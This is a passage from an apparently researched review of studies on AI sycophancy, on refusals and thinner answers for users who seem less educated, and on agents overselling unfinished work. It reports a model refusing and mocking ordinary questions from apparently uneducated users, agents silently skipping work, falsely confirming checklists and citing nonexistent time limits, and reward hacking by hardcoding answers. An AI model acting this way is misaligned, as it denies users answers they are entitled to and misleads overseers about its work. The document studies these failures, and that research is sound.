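But the split leaves out the puzzles that a model solved only some of the time. Judging from the published totals, models conceded in about 184 of the 411 conversations about these puzzles (45%), a higher rate than in either group. Well over half of all concessions on deep puzzles therefore came from models that could solve the puzzle at least some of the time. Some of these concessions may have replaced a correct first answer.

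With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 5 and Luna no longer conceded in any of their conversations about puzzles or equations (548 for Sonnet 5 and 648 for Luna). The share of deep puzzles solved on the first attempt rose from 69.9% to 100% for Sonnet 5 and from 24.4% to 98.1% for Luna. So "unsolvable" in this study means unsolvable without reasoning, a setting that the developer or user chose.

The result for Sonnet 5 is weaker than it looks, because many of the conversations where it had been most likely to give in dropped out of the comparison. At maximum reasoning, some of its replies on 14 items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems, ran past the length limit. Without reasoning, its concession rate on deep puzzles was 19.2% overall, but only 7.8% among the conversations it completed in both settings. Both models could solve nearly everything at maximum reasoning, so the experiment doesn't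 show what they do when they reason at full length and still can't find the answer. That situation matters most for very hard requests, and testing it would take harder puzzles.

### Misalignment, incapacity or reasonable updating

Deference could be a sensible response to uncertainty. People do the same thing, and psychologists distinguish going along with others to keep the peace from going along because the others may know better. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, looked for both in seven language models. They asked each model the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and measured how much its answers varied, using entropy:

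H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that went to each option. H is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then had the model choose from a shorter list of options, suggested a wrong option that was not on the list, and asked whether it would switch.

Across the four sets of questions, models switched an average of 10% to 29% of the time when their answers had been completely consistent (H = 0), and 30% to 40% of the time when their answers had varied. For GPT-5.4 on economics questions, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9%. Uncertainty therefore explains part of what other studies count as sycophancy, but not all of it, since models also switched when they had been consistent.

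Guo and colleagues call these consistent cases "pure sycophancy", which is probably too strong. Their basic prompt only asked the model to consider another option and didn't say the user believed it. A model can also be consistently wrong, and then it has good reason to reconsider. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of economists, models generally switched more often.

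Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to a user is one case of the general and useful habit of revising an answer when new information arrives. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on questions the models had already answered correctly, this time adding a claim in favour of a wrong option. Models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

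The same experiments tested whether models agreed in order to please the user. In one condition the model was told that the user would see its answer, and in another that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both, which is evidence against a strategy of telling users what they want to hear while privately holding another view. Preference-based training could still be a cause, because it could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight no matter who sees the answer.

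If sycophancy and useful updating are closely linked, reducing one may reduce the other. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's suggestion in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source then offered the right answer, so by resisting suggestions, Opus 5 also missed corrections. These correct suggestions help to explain why Sonnet 5 yielded so much more often here than in the pressure test, where it conceded only 0.5% of plain facts, as does the fact that another model had found the wrong suggestions plausible.

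Shapira and colleagues found the same link inside two small open models. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

Some concessions are still unreasonable. Suppose a puzzle has seven possible answers, the model can't rule out any of them, and users who sound sure are right 40% of the time. The user's answer is then the best guess available, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. In a good reply, the model would say that the user's answer might be correct but that it hasn't been able to check it. The pressure test counted a reply as a concession only if the model committed to the user's answer, even with hedging. If the model said only that it could no longer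 tell which answer was right, the reply did not count.

Deference therefore has separate parts that call for different judgments. Failing to solve the puzzle is incapacity, at least with reasoning off. Leaning towards the user's answer can be reasonable. Confirming an answer without checking it could be misalignment, but only if the model could detect that it hadn't checked. The study doesn't establish that models can detect this, though it does show that they often check in the reply when checking is easy, for example by quoting the clue that the user's answer contradicts. The experiment proposed earlier, which asks a model the same neutral question after good and bad answers, could test whether models can detect when they haven't checked.

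The difference matters to the user even when the model's own answer was no better. Someone who arrives with a wrong answer and gets a different wrong answer at least learns that the model disagrees. If the model confirms their answer, they have less reason to check it.

How firmly an assistant should keep to its answer also depends on who is asking. Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for doctors should stay open to correction, while a tool for patients should be firmer because patients usually lack the expertise to correct it. But firmness only helps if the tool is right. In an atypical case, such as the asthma attack whose severity ChatGPT Health kept underestimating, a patient who insists that something is seriously wrong may be giving the model information it needs.

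### Harder facts and surer users

Puzzles are an artificial test, but factual questions show a similar pattern. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open-weight models about 42,600 short factual questions, both alone and with a user's opinion. They estimated each question's difficulty by counting how many of three reference models answered it correctly. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly without the user's opinion. It gives the share the model got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer, averaged over nine topics.

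| Reference models that answered correctly | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (hardest) | 43.8% |
| One | 35.0% |
| Two | 24.7% |
| All three (easiest) | 12.2% |

A model that answers a very hard question correctly once may have been lucky, so some of these cases are closer to deference than to flips. The result for users is the same, because they could have received the right answer if they hadn't mentioned the wrong one. On the hardest questions, models also assigned a higher probability to their answers when the user gave a wrong opinion than when they answered alone, while on the easiest questions the probability barely changed. A user's mistake can therefore make a model sound more certain on the questions it answers least reliably.

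The wording of the user's opinion also mattered. "I am not very sure" was among the least persuasive wordings, so people who are confident and wrong are at greater risk than people who express doubt. The most persuasive wording asked what "we" think, which presented the opinion as shared. It lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, compared with 16 for the next most persuasive. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task, since a model could interpret it as a request to report what the group believes.

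Claims of expertise made little difference in this study and in the pressure test, but they mattered in the work by Guo and colleagues. The studies used different wording and questions, so it isn't clear which result would hold for ordinary conversations. A recurring finding is that models give way more often on questions they are less able to answer.

### Reasoning that covers for a wrong answer

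Reasoning can lead a model to argue for the user's claim instead of checking it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six older models, using questions that came with a suggested wrong answer. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When o3-mini had the right answer to begin with, it switched to the user's wrong one in 5.5% of cases without written reasoning and 1.3% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the rate from 8.1% to 17.2%.

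When three small open models gave in to the user, their written reasoning often hid why. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then ended on the user's choice. Less often, it contained a calculation error or an invented fact that supported the user's choice. On questions of opinion, it tended to list only the advantages of the option the user had suggested. The sentences were about as long and complex as in unbiased reasoning, and the tone was similar.

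Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive, but a small model can make calculation errors without any intent to deceive, and those that happen to support the user's answer are most likely to end in a concession. Whatever the cause, a user who couldn't check the original claim now has to check a page of plausible argument for it. None of the six models is current, and the absence of concessions at maximum reasoning suggests that strong models do much better on problems they can solve. A long, one-sided argument remains a risk on problems they can't solve.

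### Models trained to be warm

Models can also become more agreeable without preference-based training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to imitate the rewritten replies, using no preference ratings.

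The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also tested questions with added statements about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes. Some versions also included a false belief.

The summary reports that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors than the original models, but the averages were lower. Warmth training added 7.4 points to the error rate on plain questions. This gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the question contained a false belief, and 12.1 points when it contained both a false belief and an emotion. It narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

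Several checks point to warmth as the cause. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the main effect only to 7.0 points. All but the smallest of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

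The experiment shows that this kind of training can cause the problem, but not how large the problem is in the chatbots people use now. All five models are old, and major developers use more elaborate training that may reward accuracy alongside warmth. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained on ordinary conversations, and training on the intimate conversations a companion app might use could have a stronger effect. Deployed systems can also be sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality in 2025 for that reason.

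In the more recent pressure test, the eight newer models conceded in 14.9% of conversations when users said they felt hopeless, almost exactly the rate for plain repetition. Sadness alone therefore doesn't seem to make current general-purpose models give in more often. But the test used models without a system prompt, so it can't show how a model behaves after a company customises it to be a friend or counsellor. Small companies can do this with methods much like those in the warmth experiment, and their users are more likely than most to write when they are sad.

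## Refusals and thinner answers for users who seem less educated

A model may also answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. Experiments measure this effect separately from the question's difficulty by keeping the question fixed and varying only cues about the user, such as a short biography, a dialect or the use of medical terms.

### Biographies placed before the question

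Poole-Dayan and colleagues first posted their study in 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference in January 2026. They placed short biographies before 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another described Alexei, a man from a small Russian village who had little schooling and wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the models also answered them without a biography.

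Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no user biography. Neither trait alone had this effect, as Claude refused 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.8% from highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B refused slightly less often with a biography than without one.

In one refusal, Claude told a user from a Russian village that a question about ovulation was unrelated to the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music, and suggested another topic. In their analysis of the refusals, the researchers judged 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

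The cleanest test of the effect of education used four biographies in matched pairs, with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, so a refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer.

| Biography | Claude, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | Llama, SciQ | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
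| None | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 44.1 |
| US, high education | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 79.9 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| Iran, high education | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 48.4 |
| US, low education | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| Iran, low education | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 50.1 |

Given the biography of a less educated Iranian, Claude lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on SciQ and 12 on TruthfulQA, which every model found harder. The share of questions it failed to answer correctly rose sevenfold on SciQ, from 4.4% to 30.7%, and by about half on TruthfulQA. If Claude's unequal treatment of users grew with difficulty, its losses would have been larger on TruthfulQA.

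With another set of biographies, however, all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops on SciQ were not significant. GPT-4's and Llama's performance also dropped more on the TruthfulQA questions designed to trap models than on the other TruthfulQA questions. Answers for users who seem less educated may therefore worsen most where a popular misconception suggests a wrong answer, but the study doesn't show that they generally worsen most on hard questions. The university's announcement, MIT News' *Study*, describes significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions, yet GPT-4 had no significant drop in the matched pairs.

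Llama's results are also odd because its SciQ score fell more with the biography of a highly educated American (21 points) than with that of a less educated one. All four biographies raised its score on TruthfulQA. A small model may do worse on science questions when irrelevant text comes first, whatever that text says about education.

All three models are now outdated, so the figures can't be generalized to current chatbots. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves this way, and that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

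Several of Claude's replies are in the first person, as if Claude were the villager. One opens with a stage direction about speaking broken English, then says that people "in my village" don't worry about investing. The prompt contained only a biography and a question, so Claude may have taken the biography as a character to play, and a model playing an unschooled man would naturally get science questions wrong. Role-play can't explain the replies that address the user directly, such as the one about ovulation. By the Codex test, those refusals are fairly clear cases of misalignment, because Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users and these users had plainly asked for an answer.

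Perez and colleagues described a related pattern in 2022, which they called sandbagging. Models endorsed misconceptions more readily for users who claimed to be very uneducated than for users who claimed to be very educated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that this work used only TruthfulQA and unreleased models, and that it reported no baseline. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether the "uneducated" users got worse answers than usual or the "educated" users got better ones.

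### Newer models and other signs of identity

The biography experiment is less artificial than it once was, because a chatbot that stores facts from past conversations has something like a biography of its user. Some newer tests vary race and nationality instead of education.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. Other prompts had no biography and gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singlish or standard English.

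Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but it refused outright in only 38 of these cases and evaded the task in the rest, for example by asking for the full prompt. It evaded the task 630 times with the Black biography, more than a quarter of those prompts, and 848 times with the white and Singaporean biographies combined. Without a biography, it did so 116 times in African American Vernacular English, 95 times in standard English and 16 times in Singlish.

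Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets past safety filters triggered by a stated identity. But even the white biography drew more than four times as many evasions as a plain instruction in standard English, so much of the gap comes from including any biography at all. Race still made a difference, since the three biographies differed by a single word and the Black biography drew about 50% more evasions than the average of the other two. The vernacular instruction drew only slightly more evasions than the standard English one, so Gemma's evasions on this task depended mainly on what users stated about themselves rather than how they wrote.

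*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals when users from eight identity groups asked GPT-4 and a LLaMA model for career advice. Answers averaged about 145 to 155 words for every group, although the tone varied. Career advice gives a model little reason to refuse, so this was a weak test for differences in refusals.

### Accurate answers that leave things out

Researchers can easily count refusals and words, but they have more difficulty detecting fluent, accurate answers that leave out information the user needs to judge or act. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this problem, called underinformative simplification.

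The study began with 60 low-risk medical questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine and how it works. Each question had eight versions, combining English or Chinese, a formal or colloquial style, and wording that suggested high or low health literacy, meaning the ability to understand and use health information. High-literacy wording used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while low-literacy wording used everyday language. Combining each version with three openings and three framings, such as a mention of official guidelines, produced 4,320 prompts. Five models answered every prompt, giving 21,600 baseline responses.

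GPT-5.4-mini scored each response from 1 (fully informative) to 5 (no medical substance), using a checklist from medical guidelines to judge completeness. A score of 2 means the answer keeps the core information. A score of 3 means a vague phrase replaces something the user needs, such as a threshold or a next step. People also scored 230 of the responses, and their scores matched the model's 82% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

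Refusals had nearly disappeared, and the models added few disclaimers. Two medically trained researchers found no factual errors in the 230 responses. The benchmark covers only English and Chinese, so these results may not hold in languages with much less training text, including many African languages.

To compare treatment, Xu and colleagues subtract one average score for underinformative simplification, S, from another. For health literacy in English, their differential treatment index is

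DTI = S(English, formal, low literacy) − S(English, formal, high literacy)

A positive value means that low-literacy wording drew thinner answers. A second index changes only the language. A third changes everything at once:

DTI = S(Chinese, colloquial, low literacy) − S(English, formal, high literacy)

The literacy index was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.081 to 0.152, and the Chinese equivalent ranged from 0.087 to 0.189. In a regression on all responses, low-literacy wording raised the simplification score by 0.117 points. It also made answers 0.099 points less complete and 0.078 points less actionable, meaning they gave fewer concrete next steps. Colloquial style had almost no effect on simplification (−0.003), so the simplification came from the missing terms and structure, not from informality. Every model except Llama gave fuller answers to Chinese prompts than to English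 ones.

| Model | Average simplification score | Rise with low-literacy wording | Change with the mitigation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | +0.09 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

Low-literacy wording has a small average effect, and a user's choice of model matters more. Llama scored 0.65 points worse than GPT-5.4, over five times the effect of the wording. But some individual answers changed by much more than the average. Depending on the model, the low-literacy version scored at least one point worse in 17% to 26% of matched pairs and at least two points worse in 1% to 3%.

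Those percentages count only the pairs that got worse. Low-literacy wording makes a thin answer more likely but doesn't reliably produce one. For GPT-5.4, 510 of 2,160 pairs worsened by one point and 53 by two or more, a total of at least 616 points. The net worsening was only about 340 points, so the wording must also have improved other answers by at least 275 points in total.

The paired questions are also not always equally hard. One high-literacy version asks how to score the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. The colloquial low-literacy version mentions only a "7-question checklist" about worry, so the model has to work out which questionnaire the user means. Two medically trained researchers approved every version as preserving the clinical content, but a vaguer question is probably harder to answer completely. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from this added difficulty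 rather than from unequal treatment. In either case, users who don't know the test's name can't supply it, and they get a worse answer.

### Real posts and an attempted remedy

Xu and colleagues also gave the models 300 real posts from people seeking medical help, half from Reddit and half from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that gave thin answers on the benchmark tended to give thin answers to these posts too. Across ten combinations of model and language, the rank correlations ran from 0.71 to 0.87. This supports the benchmark's ranking of models, though ten is a small sample. It doesn't confirm the literacy gap, because the check didn't compare answers to posts that suggested high literacy with answers to posts that suggested low literacy.

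Adding context did little to get users fuller answers. In English, citing an official guideline made answers 0.116 points thinner, about as much as low-literacy wording did. Telling the model "I know you are not a doctor" made them 0.056 points thinner. In Chinese, neither addition made much difference.

A system prompt worked better for some models. Xu and colleagues worked with medical experts to write one that instructed models to let a user's wording affect the language of an answer but not its medical substance. Claude's simplification score improved by about 8% and Qwen's by about 6%, while GPT-5.4 and Llama improved slightly. DeepSeek got slightly worse: about a fifth of its answers became thinner, and a smaller share became fuller. These results are averages over all versions of the questions, so they don't show whether the gap between high- and low-literacy wording narrowed.

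### Spelling, tone and format

Many people write clearly in their own language but make mistakes in English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese requests for help with writing tasks and had a model translate them into English of varying quality, with levels from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters). 34 open models answered a shared sample of 5,000 prompts. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5, using a good translation of each request that showed what the user had meant.

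Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-level improvement in the prompt, depending on the dimension, and about 0.21 points higher for a tenfold increase in model size. If the effect of the prompt is the same at every level, going from the worst to the best level on the most influential dimension would correspond to a gain of about 0.42 points, the same as two tenfold increases in model size.

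Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes are less to blame than weak vocabulary and organisation. This is true of what the models copied from requests, since they seldom repeated a user's spelling mistakes but tended to give less organised replies to disorganised requests. For the overall quality of the answer, however, mechanics (which includes spelling) and content were the two most influential dimensions.

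The results for mechanics are also better evidence of unequal treatment than those for content, because a misspelt request usually keeps its meaning. Prompts at the lowest content level were meant to contain vague or off-topic ideas, so they may have given the models less information. However, a model produced the mistakes by imitating poor English, and real learners may make different ones.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) changed the tone of patients' messages while aiming to keep the clinical facts the same. A model added hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" to make patients sound unsure, or exclamations to make them sound expressive. Four older models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed tests or a referral.

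The researchers concluded that tone affects models more than clinicians, but their measure doesn't establish this. They used mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the reworded one. It is always low for a model that nearly always gives the same answer, and these models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends it in 2% of cases and never changes its answer when the tone changes would score 0.14 bits. A clinician who recommends it half the time and changes one answer in ten would score 0.53 bits, despite being less consistent.

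Gourabathina and colleagues found the opposite pattern for format. They turned written cases into conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and then into summaries of the patient's replies. When they read the summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and asked for fewer tests and referrals, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some changes in individual cases reflect differences between students, but those differences wouldn't shift the averages so far in one direction. The summaries may have left out worrying details. If so, a patient whose account reaches a clinician through an AI summary could receive less care even if the clinician judges the summary sensibly.

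### What simplification costs

Models can leave out a lot of information when users ask for a simple answer, which nobody in the MIRA prompts did. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models to define words with several meanings, such as "bat", in *Simplifications are Absolutists*. They counted a definition as complete if it covered every meaning or made clear that there might be others.

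| Request | Complete definitions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary definition | 69% to 84% |
| "In simple language" | 22% to 44% |
| "Like I am 5 years old" | 1% to 16% |

A one-line reminder that some words have more than one meaning recovered much of the loss. For Llama 4 Maverick, it raised the share of complete definitions by 39 percentage points when the prompt asked for simple language and by 51 points when it asked for an explanation for a five-year-old. The model could therefore explain the other meanings in simple words, but usually didn't without the reminder. An adult learning English might make the same request and would have more use for the other meanings than a five-year-old, for whom one may be enough.

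Medical answers can lose information in the same way. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, tested 25 models on 533 questions that patients commonly ask. They checked whether each answer kept the essential information by having another model use it to answer a multiple-choice question. They measured reading level as a US school grade, using a formula based on word and sentence length.

On requests for advice, Qwen2.5-7B's answers passed the information check 85.5% of the time with no reading-level instruction. When the researchers asked for grade 6, it wrote at grade 3.6 and passed 69.8% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B wrote closer to the target, at grade 5.2, and its pass rate barely changed, from 72.3% to 73.0%. Small differences mean little with 159 questions in this group, but Qwen's drop suggests that a model can lose information by making its answers much simpler than the user asked.

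Qiu and colleagues also trained models to write more readably by rewarding answers near a grade 6 reading level with few medical terms. On the same requests for advice, the trained Llama's score fell from 73.0% to 64.8%, although its reading level stayed about the same. In one example, a trained model asked about cholesterol drugs still mentioned statins but merged the other types into one vague sentence. Penalising medical terms can remove drug names that patients need to recognise on a prescription.

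### When plain language withholds

There is a good case for leaving things out. A patient who asks why sleep apnoea is dangerous and reads about "intermittent hypoxia" may learn nothing, even from a complete answer. In the Oxford trial, people did little better than chance when choosing among the conditions a model suggested, so longer answers don't automatically lead to better decisions. MIRA scores what an answer contains but doesn't test what readers understand. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a threshold for how much lost information prevents someone from making a judgment, and that their results are not direct evidence of harm. These experiments also don't allow follow-up questions, which people can ask in practice.

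People can't ask about a threshold or warning sign they don't know exists. Someone who uses medical terms correctly is more likely to notice a gap and know where to look, so the same omission does more harm to someone with low health literacy. Users who didn't ask for a shorter or simpler answer also aren't told that the model chose one for them.

An omission matters if the missing fact could change what the person does. In MIRA, when GPT-5.4 answered a question in Chinese about caffeine in pregnancy, the low-literacy version left out the enzyme that explains why a foetus clears caffeine slowly. It scored one point worse but was still useful. When GPT-5.4 answered a question about choosing foods with a low glycaemic index, which measures how quickly food raises blood sugar, the low-literacy version left out the cut-off of 55. It scored two points worse, and a shopper comparing foods would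 need that number. Most of the losses in MIRA were of one point, and many of these may be harmless. The two-point losses are rarer and more worrying, and including a number like 55 hardly makes an answer harder to read.

### Proposed causes

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference-based training is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic probably favour answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to offer misconceptions to users who resemble those raters. This would require training data that links signs of a user's education to raters' beliefs, but the biography experiment didn't examine any training data. The explanation fits the extra accuracy losses of GPT-4 and Llama on questions designed to exploit misconceptions, but it doesn't explain why Claude refused to discuss ovulation.

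Learned stereotypes may explain more of Claude's behaviour. Research has found that native English speakers tend to judge non-native speakers as less intelligent and competent. A model trained on text by people who hold this view could pick it up, and Claude's mock dialect suggests this may have happened. Caution may also contribute. Claude told one user that it would not want to guess and possibly mislead them, although it answered the same question correctly for others. If training penalises wrong answers more than refusals, a model may learn to refuse when a user seems likely to misunderstand.

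Xu and colleagues suggest that answers are thinner because models infer a lack of expertise from simple wording and then simplify the medical content along with the language. Another possible explanation is that models imitate ordinary text, where a vague question often gets a vague reply, without inferring anything about the user. Zhou and colleagues observed that replies tend to mirror a request's vocabulary and organisation, which fits this second explanation.

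Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the signals conflict. For example, a self-described nurse would ask a question in everyday words, and someone who mentions leaving school early would ask it in technical terms. If the answers depend on the wording, imitation is the likelier cause, but if they depend on the description, the model is reacting to the person. Telling a model to ignore who is asking could help with stereotypes but would do little about imitation. Having the model restate the question precisely before answering might work better for imitation.

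## Unfinished and oversold work on hard tasks

An AI agent that works for hours on a large task can leave part of it undone and may not say so in its final report. Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research describes agents that skipped the harder parts of a task, stopped early, said they had finished and played down problems.

### What Greenblatt observed

Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A) and to test some variations. Greenblatt told the model that it was working alone and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project or did less than asked, without disclosing this in its report. The parts it skipped were usually the harder ones, where it was more likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result.

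In another case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one operation pause while others run. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It did no testing of its own and left out the interruptions that the plan called for. In its report, it described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

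Greenblatt tried to stop this with a checklist and a program that let the model finish only after it printed a sentence confirming that the checklist was complete. The model sometimes printed the sentence when the checklist wasn't complete. It also blamed time limits that didn't exist. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete but cheated more often, including well over half the time on some kinds of task. Greenblatt had moved to harder tasks by then, which may explain the increase.

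The post calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking. Across many kinds of task, the model makes its work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt suspects the tendency is a collection of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't think a deliberate plan or a coherent hidden goal is behind it.

The evidence comes mainly from one person's use of the models, and it is often unclear whether a failure reflects misalignment or incapacity. Greenblatt often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less unfinished or oversold work. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less.

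Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the models of that time as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

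### How grading can reward a skipped part

A small example with invented numbers shows how the kind of grading that Greenblatt blames could teach a model to skip work.

Suppose a training task has an easy part, which the model always completes, and a hard part, which it completes in 40% of attempts. The grader gives 1 point to work that looks complete and 0 to work that doesn't. A failed attempt usually leaves signs, such as an error message, so the grader overlooks only 10% of failures. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 points on average.

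The model could also skip the hard part and write a report that doesn't say so. Nothing crashes, and the grader overlooks the omission 70% of the time, so this earns 0.70 points on average. Suppose the grader gives 0.40 points for the rest of the work if the model admits it skipped the hard part.

| What the model does | Grader misses 70% of silent omissions | Grader misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the hard part | 0.46 | 0.46 |
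| Skips it and says so | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Skips it silently | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the model begins by attempting the hard part 90% of the time and silently skipping it 10% of the time, its average score under the careless grader is 0.484. The skipped versions score 0.216 above that average, and the honest attempts score 0.024 below it. Training makes above-average behaviour more likely, so silent skipping becomes more common even if the model never works out that it scores better.

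More generally, let s be the chance of completing the hard part, f the chance that the grader misses a failed attempt, and m the chance that it misses a silent omission. Skipping silently pays better than trying when

m > s + (1 − s) × f

With the careless grader, this holds whenever the model's chance of success is below 67%. The better grader lowers that threshold to 22%. Better grading therefore removes the incentive on more tasks, but not on the hardest ones. Only a grader that catches silent omissions at least as often as failed attempts removes it at every level of difficulty.

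### Whether harder tasks produce more cheating

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as copying the expected answers into a program instead of computing them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this more as tasks get harder. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played three text games at five difficulty levels. The researchers made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more times.

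The models could also browse a small set of files, which included the hidden solution and source code with an exploitable bug. Software recorded whenever a model opened the solution or used the bug, so the result didn't depend on anyone judging a transcript. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough.

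Opening a file is weak evidence of cheating if the rules don't forbid it. But hacking continued at a lower rate even when the instructions banned it. Pressure had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less when the prompt raised the stakes. In a separate test where models remembered earlier games, those that had hacked once almost always did so again, which could matter on long tasks.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Small models that had learned to cheat in training cheated less on difficult LeetCode programming problems than on the easier HumanEval set, and their highest rate on LeetCode was 14%. The paper attributes this to successful cheating being harder on LeetCode. In the games, the shortcut remained available as honest play got harder, so the two results are compatible.

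Most failures on hard problems are not cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 problems labeled hard by a programming benchmark, along with test files the agents could read and edit. On the 145 clearly stated problems, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in 0.7% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. Between 21% and 37% of each agent's submissions were legitimate attempts that were wrong. Claude Code also submitted partial solutions in 20.7% of cases, such as programs that handled small inputs and returned a fixed answer for large ones. The researchers count these partial solutions as misaligned but acknowledge they might be a model's best effort.

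The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The agents hardcoded answers to four, three and two of these problems respectively. Nine problems are too few to give precise rates, but the contrast suggests that an agent is much more likely to cheat when no honest solution will pass.

### Impossible tasks

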